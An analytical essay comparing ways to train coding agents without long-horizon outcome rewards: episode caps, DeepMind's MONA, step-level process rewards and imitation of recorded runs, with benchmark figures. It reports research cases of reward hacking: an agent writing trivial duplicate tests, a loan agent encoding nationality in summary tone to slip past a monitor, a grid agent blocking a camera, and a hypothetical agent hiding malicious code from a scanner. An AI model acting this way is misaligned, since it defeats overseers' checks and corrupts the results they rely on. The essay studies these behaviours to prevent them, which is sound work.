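The *Kimi-Dev* experiments give a rough idea of how much recovery adds in software repair. The team tested each fine-tuned agent's code twice, once after the agent had finished its first fix but before it reran its test, and again at the end of the run. Over three attempts at each of the 500 issues, the agent built on Kimi-Dev had 605 correct first fixes and 113 more successes by the end. The agent built on the original base model had 484, and 94 more by the end. In both cases, about one success in six came after the first fix. The team calls the count coarse because it includes the benefit of writing tests along the way.

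For example, a user of SymPy, a mathematics library, reported that symbols had gained an attribute they should not have. In 40 single-reply attempts, Kimi-Dev never picked the right file to edit. When it worked as an agent, its first fix also failed, but its test showed that the attribute was still there. It then wrote a short script to inspect every class that symbols inherit from, found the one at fault and corrected it. Agents built on earlier stages of the same model saw the same failure but did not find the cause.

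This agent learned to work over many actions by imitating Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and to reason about code through single-reply RL. The team also varied how many actions the agents could take after fine-tuning. The agent built on Kimi-Dev kept solving more issues as the limit rose beyond 70 actions, whereas the one built on the original base model levelled off at about 50. Long reasoning within a single reply may therefore teach some of the persistence that long runs need. During the RL stage, the team allowed up to 64,000 tokens of context, and the replies lengthened as training went on. A strict cap on tokens might therefore forbid such training, even though a cap on actions would permit it.

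### Raising the limit in stages

The most direct test is to change the limit on episode length and train again. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025) did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on text adventure quests that a perfect player finishes in four steps, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained to repair software under limits of 10, 25 and 40 tool calls.

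*KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses far longer tasks. Its agent, built on a 106-billion-parameter model, reads a machine-learning paper and writes code to reproduce its main results. The test, PaperBench, covers 20 papers. Another AI model checks the code against a list of requirements that the paper's authors wrote or approved, and awards partial credit up to 100. A full attempt can take 12 hours.

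The training data for SFT was thousands of recorded runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on papers that an automated pipeline had collected and supplied with marking schemes. The runs were too long for the model being trained to take in at once, so Liu and colleagues cut each run into overlapping pieces and started every piece with the same opening, which contained the task and the reading of the paper. A piece from the eighth hour contained the paper and the recent history, but not everything in between. This SFT stage raised the average score from 38.63 to 55.92 and increased the agent's work per paper from 115 actions and 1.5 hours to 733 actions and 8.9 hours.

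RL followed in stages. In the first, the software stopped every attempt after 2 hours and the judge scored whatever code existed. Later stages raised the limit to 4 and then 6 hours. The team again cut the runs into pieces for training, but this did not shorten the horizon over which the agent was rewarded. The judge scored each run when it reached its time limit, so an early piece apparently got credit for code that the agent wrote hours later.

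| Experiment | Limits on each episode | Score before RL (%) | Score after RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Ammanabrolu, text game | 6, 8, 12, 16 steps | 5, 9, 15, 17 | 55, 73, 80, 88 |
| Wang and Ammanabrolu, software repair | 10, 25, 40 tool calls | 3, 4, 4 | 3, 18, 22 |
| Liu and colleagues, reproducing papers | 2, 4, 6 hours | 55.92 | 57.29, 58.65, 62.59 |

In the game, performance falls faster as the limit approaches the minimum number of steps the task requires. Halving the limit from 16 steps to 8 lowers performance by 15 points, and removing two more steps lowers it by another 18. The failure rate is 27% at 8 steps and 12% at 16, although Wang and Ammanabrolu call the gains above 8 steps marginal. In software repair, lowering the limit from 40 calls to 25 reduces performance by 4 points, and lowering it to 10 eliminates the entire gain from RL.

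Both curves exaggerate the effect of a cap on training. The limits also apply during testing, which is why the untrained game player improves from 5% to 17% as its limit rises. A cap on training alone would not limit how long the finished agent could work. In software repair, Wang and Ammanabrolu also raised the amount of text the agent could handle from 3,000 to 6,000 tokens, so the 10-call agent had less room to read code as well as fewer actions. They tested on only 25 software tasks, so the rise from 18% to 22% is about one task.

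The KLong gains follow a different pattern, at 1.4, 1.4 and 3.9 points as the limit rises. The largest gain came with the longest episodes, but the stages appear to follow one another, so the 6-hour agent had also received more training than the 2-hour agent. Without a run that used the same computation on 2-hour episodes throughout, nobody can say how much of the 5.3-point difference between the two agents comes from longer episodes.

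Scores on individual papers also vary a lot. On one paper the agent went from 46 before RL to 39, 72 and 47 at the three limits, and on another from 43 to 1, 36 and 36. Given the spread across the 20 papers, each of the three gains has a standard error of three to four points, so none is clearly different from zero. The total gain from RL was 6.67 points, about two standard errors, and scores rose on 14 papers and fell on 6. SFT added 17 points, much more than RL did, which fits the pattern in other experiments that copied a stronger model.

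The KLong agent's skill carried over weakly to other tests. After all the RL stages, it fixed 314 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, up from 304 before RL. It completed 8 tasks instead of 7 on a 48-task version of Terminal-Bench Hard, and 23 instead of 15 on SEC-bench, a set of 300 software security tasks. It beat the median human entry in 6 of 22 machine-learning competitions, up from 5. All four scores rose, but the first two gains are well within chance. These results suggest that episodes of several hours add little for a company whose customers mainly want ordinary bug fixes, at least when the RL tasks come from another field.

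### Training on short tasks and testing on long ones

A capped developer needs to know whether training on short tasks helps with long ones. Wang and Ammanabrolu's game gives a small example. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on four-step quests in two rooms. On four-step quests in eight rooms, it succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 68% for a model trained there and 7% for an untrained one, so the short training gave about 70% of the gain from direct training. On eight-step quests, it succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 59% for direct training and 1% for no training, or about 20% of the gain. The eight-step quests also had twice as many rooms and objects as the training quests, so length is not the only difference, but quadrupling the rooms alone had reduced success much less.

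Adding demonstrations closed this gap. Sixty worked solutions to four-step quests, followed by 400 episodes of RL on the same kind of quest, gave 59% on the eight-step quests, the same as direct RL on them. One hundred worked solutions without any RL gave 55%. A restricted developer could use either method. But the results were erratic. Eighty worked solutions gave only 29%, so the exact match at 59% may be luck. The researchers also did not publish a score for demonstrations followed by RL on long quests, which an unrestricted developer would try.

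*KLong* limited each RL attempt to 6 hours, although the fine-tuned agent worked for 8.9 hours on an average paper. RL on these truncated attempts still seems to have helped. The judge could award partial credit for unfinished code, and the agent had already learned from Claude's recorded runs how to continue past the sixth hour.

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that most other teams test their agents on tasks much like the ones in training. Transfer to unfamiliar tasks and environments, including from short tasks to long ones, therefore remains an open question.

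None of these experiments varies only the training limit while holding total computation constant and letting the agent run past that limit at test time. They also don't test splitting a long job into pieces that are tested and rewarded separately, which is how a developer would most likely adapt to a cap. Nor do they include the day-long software tasks that current agents often finish. If performance does fall steeply once a cap is shorter than a task needs, as in the game, a fixed cap would do more damage every year as agents take on longer tasks. A cap of 40 actions might have little effect on the bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified, but it would cover only about a twentieth of one of KLong's runs.

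## Training on judgements of each step instead of final results

A cap on episode length becomes a bigger drawback as tasks get longer. Scoring each action separately, as MONA does, avoids the cap, so the agent can train on tasks of any length.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, introduced the method. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", meaning that training is short-sighted while the overseer judging each step looks far ahead.

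### How MONA assigns credit

MONA cuts the horizon to one action and makes up for the lost foresight with a second reward:

G(t) = I(t) + A(t).

I(t) is the immediate reward the environment gives for action t. A(t) is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a fixed rule or another AI model.

In the calendar repair, the agent would still take all 100 actions, but the training software would then cut the trajectory into 100 one-action episodes. Suppose action 3 opens the file that converts time zones, and the overseer, who knows only the work so far, scores it 0.7. Action 3 gets a credit of 0.7 whether the repair later succeeds or fails. If the tests pass at the end, the reward of 1 goes only to action 100, the submission. The final result therefore trains only the last action, a horizon of one,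 which the restriction permits.

The overseer has to score an action without observing its consequences. If the overseer waited for the test results before scoring action 3, the reward for that action would depend on the outcome, and MONA would become ordinary RL.

Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward through an undesired strategy that takes at least two steps, no one of which is enough alone. They prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only the immediate state of the environment and the rewards for its current action, while an ordinary RL agent also has an incentive to influence every later state and reward. The proof covers only the incentives created by this stage of training, so an agent might still carry out a long hack because of goals it acquired earlier.

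### Results against ordinary RL

The team compared the two methods in three environments, each with an opportunity to cheat. In the coding environment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash agent read a simple programming problem, wrote ten tests for it and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered. The agent also earned reward for the share of its own tests that its code passed.

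After about 500 training steps, the ordinary RL agent was cheating heavily. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent earned less reward in training, but its code did better on independent tests. Its test-writing step got no reward for the code's later success, so writing easy tests gave it no advantage.

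This does not make the restriction a net benefit, because an unrestricted developer could repair the reward, for example by also scoring how much the tests cover, and then train over the full horizon. The team also told the model to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement, because it already solved such problems well. They say MONA would have taught it nothing new without that instruction.

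The second environment had the same model review invented loan applications. The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten version alone, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. In the generated data, income and expenses indicated the rewarded decision 70% of the time, and nationality indicated it every time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

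The MONA agent reached roughly that maximum. The ordinary RL agent exceeded it by conveying nationality through the tone of its summaries, which the monitor did not detect. When the team changed only the nationality labels, the ordinary agent's reward fell sharply and the MONA agent's hardly moved. The measured performance that MONA lost here came from information the agent was supposed to ignore.

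The third environment was a small grid where an agent has up to 50 moves to push a box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent can score twice by first blocking the camera with a box. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) summarizes the DeepMind team's released data on neural-network agents. Ordinary RL produced the camera trick 91.5% of the time and the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time, while MONA produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time and never produced the trick.

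MONA's overseer was perfect in that comparison, because the team computed the approval from a strategy that solves the task as intended. The team also added random errors to the approval in the same grid, using a simpler learning method instead of a neural network. The agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task as the errors grew, but even with large errors there was a horizon at which it performed strongly without cheating.

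The benefit disappeared when the approval depended on results. In one version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model made a decision from the agent's summary, and the agent's approval was the reward that decision earned. The agent learned to write summaries that swayed the frozen copy, and nationality again determined the decisions.

These tasks provide little evidence of how much performance coding agents would lose. The two language tasks lasted only two steps each, and the grid had only two boxes, so an agent had little to discover. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the AI systems of the time because developers could still detect and patch those systems' cheating.

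Heath has since replaced the perfect overseer in the camera task with a learned one. One model estimates the probability that an action belongs to intended behaviour, another estimates the probability that it belongs to cheating, and the approval is the first minus the second. The best run never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath blames the short training, which was 1,536 steps compared with about a million in the original, but a worse overseer could also be the cause. The lack of cheating is also weak evidence that the method prevents it, because an agent that rarely completes the task has had little chance to find a more elaborate trick.

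### Step rewards that leave the outcome in charge

Papers on coding agents use "process reward" for two different things. A replacement reward, like MONA's approval, takes the place of the outcome as the signal for earlier actions. A supplementary reward sits on top of the outcome reward and helps the agent learn faster. Only replacement satisfies the restriction, because a supplement leaves the long-horizon outcome reward where it was. (T1's "dense process reward" is neither, since it scores only the finished work.)

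The classic supplement is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. The developer defines a potential Φ, a number for how far the work has progressed, and rewards each action for the change it makes:

step reward at t = Φ(t) − Φ(t−1).

When the step rewards are added up over an episode, the intermediate values cancel and leave Φ(end) − Φ(start). If every episode starts and ends at the same potential, this total is the same for every run, so the step rewards cannot change which run is best. Suppose the potential in the calendar task goes from 0 to 0.3 when the agent reproduces the error, to 0.6 when it finds the faulty function, and back to 0 at the end. The step rewards are +0.3, +0.3 and −0.6, which sum to zero. The agent gets early feedback on its progress, and the tests alone decide what counts as success. The values cancel only if each action gets credit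 for all the rewards that follow, which requires the long horizon.

Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, state the general condition for step rewards to leave the best behaviour unchanged. At any point x in a task, some actions lead to the highest achievable total of step rewards, and some lead to the best achievable final result. Their Proposition 5.1 says that every behaviour that is best by step rewards is also best by final result if and only if

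(best actions by step rewards at x) ⊆ (best actions by final result at x), for every point x.

Step-reward totals don't have to match success rates, but the action with the highest total must also be the one most likely to succeed. Suppose three possible actions can earn step-reward totals of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 and lead to success 60%, 55% and 10% of the time. The first action ranks highest on both measures, so the step rewards do no harm. If the totals were 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, training would favour the second action and lower the success rate by 5 percentage points. If actions tie for the highest total, training may favour one that is less likely to succeed.

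To test the condition, Wu and colleagues built a game in which an agent must name a hidden answer. It can get clues from various tools, but each clue shrinks the prize. The game is small enough that they could compute the best strategy exactly. They rewarded the agent at each step for immediate progress towards the answer, and varied only the weight given to later progress when crediting an earlier action, from 0 (none) to 1 (full).

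With the setting at 0, the agents behaved most like a player who thinks one clue ahead. Between 0.5 and 0.7, they became more like the best strategy. The condition held at every test position only once the setting reached a value between 0.90 and 0.95, and the agents' results hardly changed beyond that. The contrast between training on outcomes and training on immediate progress also appeared in a 1.5-billion-parameter language model playing the game in ordinary English. The games are small and the step scores hand-made, so the exact thresholds will not carry over to software. But the results illustrate a general problem for a restricted developer, since training with a judge that rewards only visible progress needs a long horizon to produce good planning.

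MONA meets the condition differently, by relying on the overseer's foresight. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the future reward that a perfect player would earn, the MONA agent is itself optimal. If it equals the future reward that a particular expert would earn, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Training then favours the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards, whereas perfect imitation only matches the expert. MONA can therefore exceed its overseer's skill, but the guarantee covers only as much capability as the overseer can foresee.

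### Step scores in software agents

*SWE-TRACE* and *SWE-MILE* both use process rewards to train software agents, and both keep the final test result. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, trained two models at the phone maker vivo, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. For each issue, a model writes a checklist of what a good repair would involve, such as which files to change, what kind of edit to make and how many steps to take. Another model scores the agent's finished run against the checklist, from 0 to 1. With s for this score and γ for a constant between 0.5 and 1, the reward is

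(1 − γ) × s if the tests fail, and γ + (1 − γ) × s if they pass.

If γ is 0.7, a failed run earns at most 0.3 and a successful one at least 0.7, so the checklist only ranks runs within each group. The score is given once, after the run ends, so it does not identify which action helped. A restriction on long-horizon outcome rewards would rule out this reward as well as a plain pass-or-fail one.

Adding the checklist to outcome-rewarded RL improves the agent a little. On SWE-bench Verified, the smaller fine-tuned model scored 37.8% before RL, 36.2% after RL on test results alone, and 38.9% after RL with the checklist. The larger model scored 59.2%, 61.1% and 63.5%, in the same order. Even with the checklist, RL raised the smaller model's score by only about one point.

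*SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to potential-based shaping. The potential rises when the agent finds and reads the relevant files and when its edits make the target tests pass, and it falls when an edit breaks something that worked. The method replays each edit and runs the tests in the background on a second copy of the project, which adds about two seconds to an average run.

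Suppose an issue has four target tests and 100 tests that already pass. An edit that fixes two of the four earns 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.1. An edit that breaks one of the 100 earns 0.2 × −(0.1 + 0.5 × 0.01) = −0.021, and undoing it earns the 0.021 back, so breaking code and then repairing it yields no net step reward. Each action also receives later step rewards, discounted by distance, but only a fifth of their value, so the exact cancellation of potential-based shaping does not apply.

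The recipe adds this credit to a comparison between attempts, much like the one in the Nebius run. If 8 of 16 attempts pass, each action in a successful attempt gets about +0.53 from the outcome and each action in a failed one gets about −0.53. The outcome therefore usually counts for much more than a single step's progress, and the restriction would forbid this recipe too.

A 9-billion-parameter model trained this way improved from 53.6% to 63.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 59.4% for the same recipe without the progress credit. Cui and colleagues picked the best of several checkpoints for every method, so the absolute scores are somewhat inflated. They also reimplemented the checklist reward from *SWE-TRACE* on their model, where it beat a standard outcome-only method by 2.3 points, close to the gains Han and colleagues report.

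Adding step credit to outcome rewards strengthens the unrestricted recipe, so developers who accept the restriction would give up more. The missing experiment would keep the step credit and drop the outcome reward. A restricted developer could try rewarding each action only for the change in potential it causes, which a program can check. Results from Wu and colleagues' game suggest that such an agent would prefer quick, visible gains to groundwork.

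In *SWE-Shepherd*, Dihan and Khan (2026) used step scores without any RL on the agent. They took recorded runs on 1,794 software issues and labelled each action using simple criteria, such as whether it opened a relevant file, improved the test results or repeated earlier work. They then trained a model to predict these labels. At each step, the agent, built on GPT-5 mini, proposed several actions and took the one this model scored highest.

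This agent received no reward for final results, although the judge's training labels drew on test results. It fixed 51 of 100 issues, compared with 57 for the same agent without the judge, a difference that could be due to chance. It took fewer steps, 12.2 on average against 15.2, but cost almost twice as much per issue. The judge did not help the agent fix more issues because its scores were nearly the same for issues the agent fixed (0.489 on average) and issues it did not (0.482).

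| Work | What the step score measures | Where final results enter | With step scores (%) | Without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | Fit of the finished run to a checklist | Dominate the agent's reward | 38.9 | 36.2 |
| Han and colleagues, 30 billion parameters | Fit of the finished run to a checklist | Dominate the agent's reward | 63.5 | 61.1 |
| Cui and colleagues, 9 billion parameters | Change in files found and tests fixed | Remain in the agent's reward | 63.8 | 59.4 |
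| Dihan and Khan, GPT-5 mini | Predicted usefulness of the next action | Only in the judge's training labels | 51 (of 100 issues) | 57 |

Human judges may do better than simple rules. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports a method called Span-KTO, which uses people's feedback on how an agent worked to steer the model towards behaviour they approved of and away from behaviour they did not. The method scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for SFT, and 28.1% compared with 14.8% on a company's internal set of software tasks. The 5.6-point gain on SWE-bench Verified is larger than what outcome-rewarded RL added after strong SFT in the experiments by Sonwane's and Song's teams, though the models and data differ. Whether a restricted developer could use this feedback depends on whether the people who gave it knew how each run ended.

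### What a mistaken judge costs

Suppose the agent has two options at action 40 of the calendar repair, the point of the odd-looking edit. It can patch the screen that shows the wrong day, which leads to a successful repair 40% of the time. Or it can change how the program stores dates, in a module that seems unrelated to the complaint, which leads to a successful repair 80% of the time. The overseer does not see the connection and scores the patch 0.5 and the storage change 0.3.

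| Option at action 40 | Chance of success | Overseer's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the screen | 40% | 0.5 |
| Change how dates are stored | 80% | 0.3 |

With an outcome reward, the storage change earns 0.8 on average and the patch 0.4, so training favours the storage change even if nobody understands why it works. With MONA, the patch always earns more credit, so the agent learns to choose it and its repairs succeed 40% of the time. More training doesn't change this, because the credit doesn't depend on how many repairs fail.

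For a whole collection of tasks,

loss = share of tasks where the judge ranks the wrong action highest × average drop in success on those tasks.

If one task in ten contains such a trap and the drop is 40 points, the agent loses 4 points overall. A judge who scored the patch 0.6 and the storage change 0.7 would be badly wrong about both but do no harm, because the ranking is right. Errors that vary randomly from one attempt to the next would also tend to average out. The harmful errors are consistent ones, where the judge rates a good action as bad every time.

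Longer tasks give the judge more chances to make such errors. If a task has 20 decisions that matter and the judge is right about each one 95% of the time, it is right about all of them only 0.95²⁰ = 36% of the time. This calculation overstates the danger, because real tasks often have several good routes and agents can recover from mistakes. Still, a judge that seems reliable on single steps may be unreliable over a day's work. Judging research step by step has the same problem.

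In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede, as an extreme case, that it would be difficult, if not impossible, to produce such a move with MONA, because no human overseer would have approved it in advance. AlphaGo could safely learn from outcomes because the rules of Go define winning exactly. Software tests define success less completely, so some of an unrestricted agent's surprising moves will succeed through skill and others through cheating.

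A developer can recover part of the loss. Judging a plan is easier than inventing one, so the overseer doesn't need to be able to do the whole task. The overseer can consult a stronger predictor, such as a team of specialists or a prediction market, where people bet on whether the action will work. The agent can also explain the action before the overseer scores it. In the example, a sentence about how the program stores dates might be enough to reverse the ranking.

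The developer can also lengthen the horizon slightly. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version in which each action gets credit for environment rewards over the next few steps, plus approval of the state reached after them. If the environment rewarded a failing test that passed three actions after the storage change, a horizon of four would be enough to credit the change. In their grid world, longer horizons usually improved performance but also made cheating more common, so each extra step gives up some safety.

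### Whether the agent would game the judge instead

One objection is that approval only moves the gaming from the tests to the judge. The agent still learns whatever scores well, which may be actions that only look wise. Chatbots trained on people's ratings already tend to tell users what they want to hear. Farquhar and colleagues' own theorem supports this objection, since it implies that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence the approval for its current action.

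They reply that MONA leaves a smaller problem. An agent can still fool the overseer within one action, for example by writing code that looks up the expected answers to the tests. But it gains nothing by setting up a deception at action 3 and carrying it out at action 60, and the overseer can examine each action in full. They advise choosing steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately and using other methods against deception within a step.

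They also argue that an agent trained this way has less reason to hide things. Suppose an agent earns money by sending malicious code, and a scanner checks outgoing files. Ordinary RL would reward the agent for compressing the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compression earns extra reward only if it looks useful to the overseer, so the agent has no particular reason to learn it. This holds even if the overseer never thought about compression.

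The reply is sound for deceptions that need several steps, and the loan and coding experiments support it. It is weaker for single actions. The team says these are easier to police but acknowledges that this is a pragmatic argument. The argument becomes less convincing as a single action grows to a response of tens of thousands of tokens, or as the agent becomes much more capable than its judge.

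Protecting the overseer also increases what developers lose under the restriction. The agent's explanations help the overseer recognize a good action that looks odd, but the agent can also use them to talk the overseer into a bad one. An overseer who ignores the explanations is harder to fool but will reject more odd-looking good actions. Specialists and prediction markets carry a similar risk. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden signal in the summary and correctly bet on a high reward, and their forecast would then lead the overseer to approve the cheating.

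## Training on recorded agent runs instead of rewards

A developer can also use SFT to train a model to imitate a capable agent's recorded runs, which requires neither an outcome reward nor an overseer who can judge each step. Of the permitted substitutes, this has come closest to the results of long-horizon RL on open models.

### How a student learns from recordings

Researchers call the agent that produces the recordings the teacher, and the model that learns from them the student. The teacher attempts thousands of tasks, tests run at the end of each attempt, and the developer usually keeps only the runs that passed. The student then learns to predict what the teacher wrote at each point, given everything that came before. In the calendar repair, it reads the user's complaint and learns to predict the teacher's first search command. Then it reads the search results and learns to predict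 which file the teacher opened. Training lowers

loss = −(1 ÷ N) × sum of log p(token | everything before it),

where the sum covers the N tokens that the teacher wrote, and p is the probability that the student gives to each of them.

The sum leaves out text that the environment returned, such as file contents and test logs. This is called masking: the student receives the text as input but is not trained to predict it. At NVIDIA, Singhal and colleagues midtrained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter model, masking tool outputs for only one, and then gave both the same SFT. The masked copy fixed 37.8% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, and the other fixed 27.5%. The team suspects that predicting long, noisy outputs takes capacity away from learning the agent's own actions.

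*SWE-Lego* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how far SFT alone could take a coding agent. The teacher, an open-weight model called Qwen3-Coder with 480 billion parameters, worked on 18,409 real issues and 13,710 planted bugs. The team planted the bugs either by asking a model to rewrite a function from its description or by altering code mechanically, for example by deleting a loop. The planted bugs were easier because their fixes changed only one file on average, compared with 3.7 for the real issues. They produced 9,100 successful runs, and the real issues produced 5,010.

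The teacher sometimes found the answer in a project's version history, which already contained the real fix. Tao and colleagues deleted the later history so that the student would not learn to copy fixes from it. The leak also affects test scores. Their finished 32-billion-parameter student scored 57.6% on older copies of the SWE-bench Verified projects, which still contained the future fixes, and 52.6% on cleaned copies. Other teams' scores on the older copies may therefore be several points too high.

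Two refinements to the training helped. The first masks the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher called a tool with invalid settings, the failed call stays in the text the student reads, but the student learns only from the corrected call that follows. The second starts with short runs and adds longer ones later, because the teacher's success rate fell steadily as runs got longer.

| Stage of SWE-Lego, starting from Qwen3-32B | Gain (points) | SWE-bench Verified (%) |
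|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 23.2 |
| SFT on recorded runs | 25.6 | 48.8 |
| Masking mistakes and ordering runs by length | 3.8 | 52.6 |
| Choosing the best of 16 attempts | 6.2 | 58.8 |

For the last stage, a second model reads each attempt and estimates whether it succeeded. Tao's team trained this model on 5,000 successful and 13,000 failed runs. The recipe therefore uses final results, but never as a reward for the agent.

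The DeepSWE agent started from the same Qwen3-32B and reached 42.2% through RL without a teacher, about ten points below the student's single-attempt score. But with 16 attempts per issue, DeepSWE scored 59.0%, about the same as SWE-Lego's 58.8%, although the DeepSWE figure may include some answers read from version history. Tao and colleagues did not add RL to their finished student, so their experiment does not show what an unrestricted developer could have gained by doing so.

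### More recordings or better ones

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-SWE*, varied the number of runs. They used eight commercial and open models as teachers and collected 8,209 successful runs on real issues. SFT on these runs raised a 32-billion-parameter model from 6.4% to 38.0% on SWE-bench Verified, or 47.0% with the best of eight attempts. The score rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of runs:

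score ≈ a + b × log(number of runs),

where a and b are constants. Each doubling of the data therefore adds about the same number of points, and each further point costs more than the last. The curve had not flattened at 8,209 runs.

Producing the runs takes more resources than training on them. The SFT took only 96 processor-hours, but the teachers succeeded on 4% to 20% of their attempts, so each usable run took five to 28 attempts. Preparing the tasks was also wasteful, since only 10,169 of 146,568 candidate issues passed checks that the project could be installed and its tests worked.

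Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Prime*, found that a developer may need far fewer runs if it chooses them well. They started from 32,161 successful runs by the same Qwen3-Coder teacher and gave each run a score, the average of five parts:

- whether the agent looked at the project before editing it and ran a check after its last edit
- how often its tool calls worked, compared with other runs
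- whether it avoided repeating the same call twice in a row
- whether it avoided reading the fix in the version history
- how closely the size of its change matched the official fix

The last part multiplies two ratios. If the official fix touched two files and 30 lines and the agent's touched four files and 60 lines, the score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The team grouped similar issues and kept the best runs from each group, a tenth of the total. A language model then divided each kept run into segments, such as tracing where a function is used, and rated them from 0 to 10. Segments rated below 7 stayed in the text, but the student did not learn to reproduce them.

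| Student | Before SFT (%) | All 32,161 runs (%) | Random tenth (%) | Chosen tenth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 25.2 | 36.8 | 26.6 | 39.6 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 40.4 | 41.4 | 39.6 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 44.8 | 51.0 | 41.2 | 53.2 |

The scores in the table are for SWE-bench Verified. All three students scored higher when trained on the chosen tenth than on the full set, both on that test and on SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of 731 tasks. Two of the three gains in the table are small enough to be chance. The 53.2% is also somewhat inflated, because Zheng and colleagues used Qwen3-Coder-30B's scores on the same test to choose the share of runs to keep and the cut-off of 7. The ten-point gain for GLM-4.7-Flash is stronger evidence that choosing runs helps.

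Like MONA's approval, this method judges steps, but the judge does so after the run has ended and can compare the run with the official fix. Its mistakes also do less harm. If the judge wrongly rejects the odd-looking edit at action 40 of the calendar repair, the student only loses one good example, whereas MONA would train the agent to avoid the edit.

### Short tasks and long ones

NVIDIA's larger model, the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 Super, reached 74.3% on SWE-bench Verified without RL, after midtraining and SFT on about 430,000 agent runs. The same model scored only 15.7% on the long tasks of the DeepSWE benchmark.

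This contrast may mean that imitation teaches short repairs but not long projects, or only that the DeepSWE benchmark is much harder. Scores for other models help to distinguish between these explanations. Most of the student's recorded runs came from GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face's *GLM 5.2 FP8* gives results for this teacher and several competing models.

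| Model | SWE-bench Pro (%) | DeepSWE benchmark (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Super, after midtraining and SFT | 51.8 | 15.7 |
| GLM-5.2, its main teacher | 62.1 | 46.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 58.4 | 18 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 60.6 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.4 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2 | 58 |

DeepSWE is clearly harder for almost every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro come from companies that make heavy use of outcome-rewarded RL, and both scored below the NVIDIA student, so a low score is not evidence that a model learned by imitation. Skill at ordinary repairs also doesn't automatically bring skill at long tasks, since GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 are almost level on SWE-bench Pro but 52 points apart on DeepSWE. Scores can also change quickly between versions of a model. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, lists 66.9% for GLM-5.3 and 46.2%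 for GLM-5.2, both as reported by the developer.

Imitation looks weaker when the student is compared with its teacher. The student reached 83% of its teacher's score on SWE-bench Pro but only 34% on DeepSWE. Test set-ups may differ, and the student may be a less capable model to begin with, but much less of the teacher's skill carried over to long tasks.

Compounding errors may be one cause. A mistake puts the student in a situation that the recordings do not cover, where it is more likely to make another. Suppose the student matched its teacher except for a fixed extra chance of a fatal mistake at each action. Drops to 83% on one test and 34% on DeepSWE would then fit if the DeepSWE tasks took about six times as many actions, since 0.83⁶ is about 0.33. Recordings of agents recovering from mistakes may reduce this problem. For *SWE-Next*, Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) deliberately kept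 runs in which a test failed before the agent found the right repair, alongside runs that went smoothly.

The recordings may also have been too short. Singhal and colleagues published the lengths of 859,176 runs from an early version of their midtraining data. Only 1.6% had more than 100 turns, and 17% had just one. If the SFT data were similar, the student had few examples of the sustained work that the DeepSWE benchmark requires, and its low score is better evidence about these recordings than about imitation in general.

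Training on more recordings of the same kind would improve the model only slowly. Singhal and colleagues found that SFT was close to saturation in most of their tests. Tripling the amount of SFT raised the midtrained model's score from 72.1% to 74.3% on SWE-bench Verified and from 12.4% to 15.7% on DeepSWE. DeepSWE scores vary by about two points from run to run. At that rate of improvement, matching the teacher's 46.2% on DeepSWE would take more than nine further triplings.

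The evidence lacks a comparison with the same model after adding long-horizon RL. Singhal and colleagues found RL too expensive to run on the larger model, and 20 steps of it produced no measurable improvement in the smaller one. NVIDIA's released version of the smaller model, which went through RL after SFT, scored 51.6% on SWE-bench Verified, while the research versions trained only with SFT scored 60.7% to 64.5%. The training data and test setup also differed, so the lower score is not evidence that RL did harm.

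### Whether imitation can replace outcome rewards

The teacher models in these experiments come from companies that use outcome-rewarded RL, so a student that copies them acquires some of the skill that RL produced. Tao and colleagues compare a student with an agent trained by RL, but that comparison does not show that the skill would exist if every developer had given up outcome-rewarded RL.

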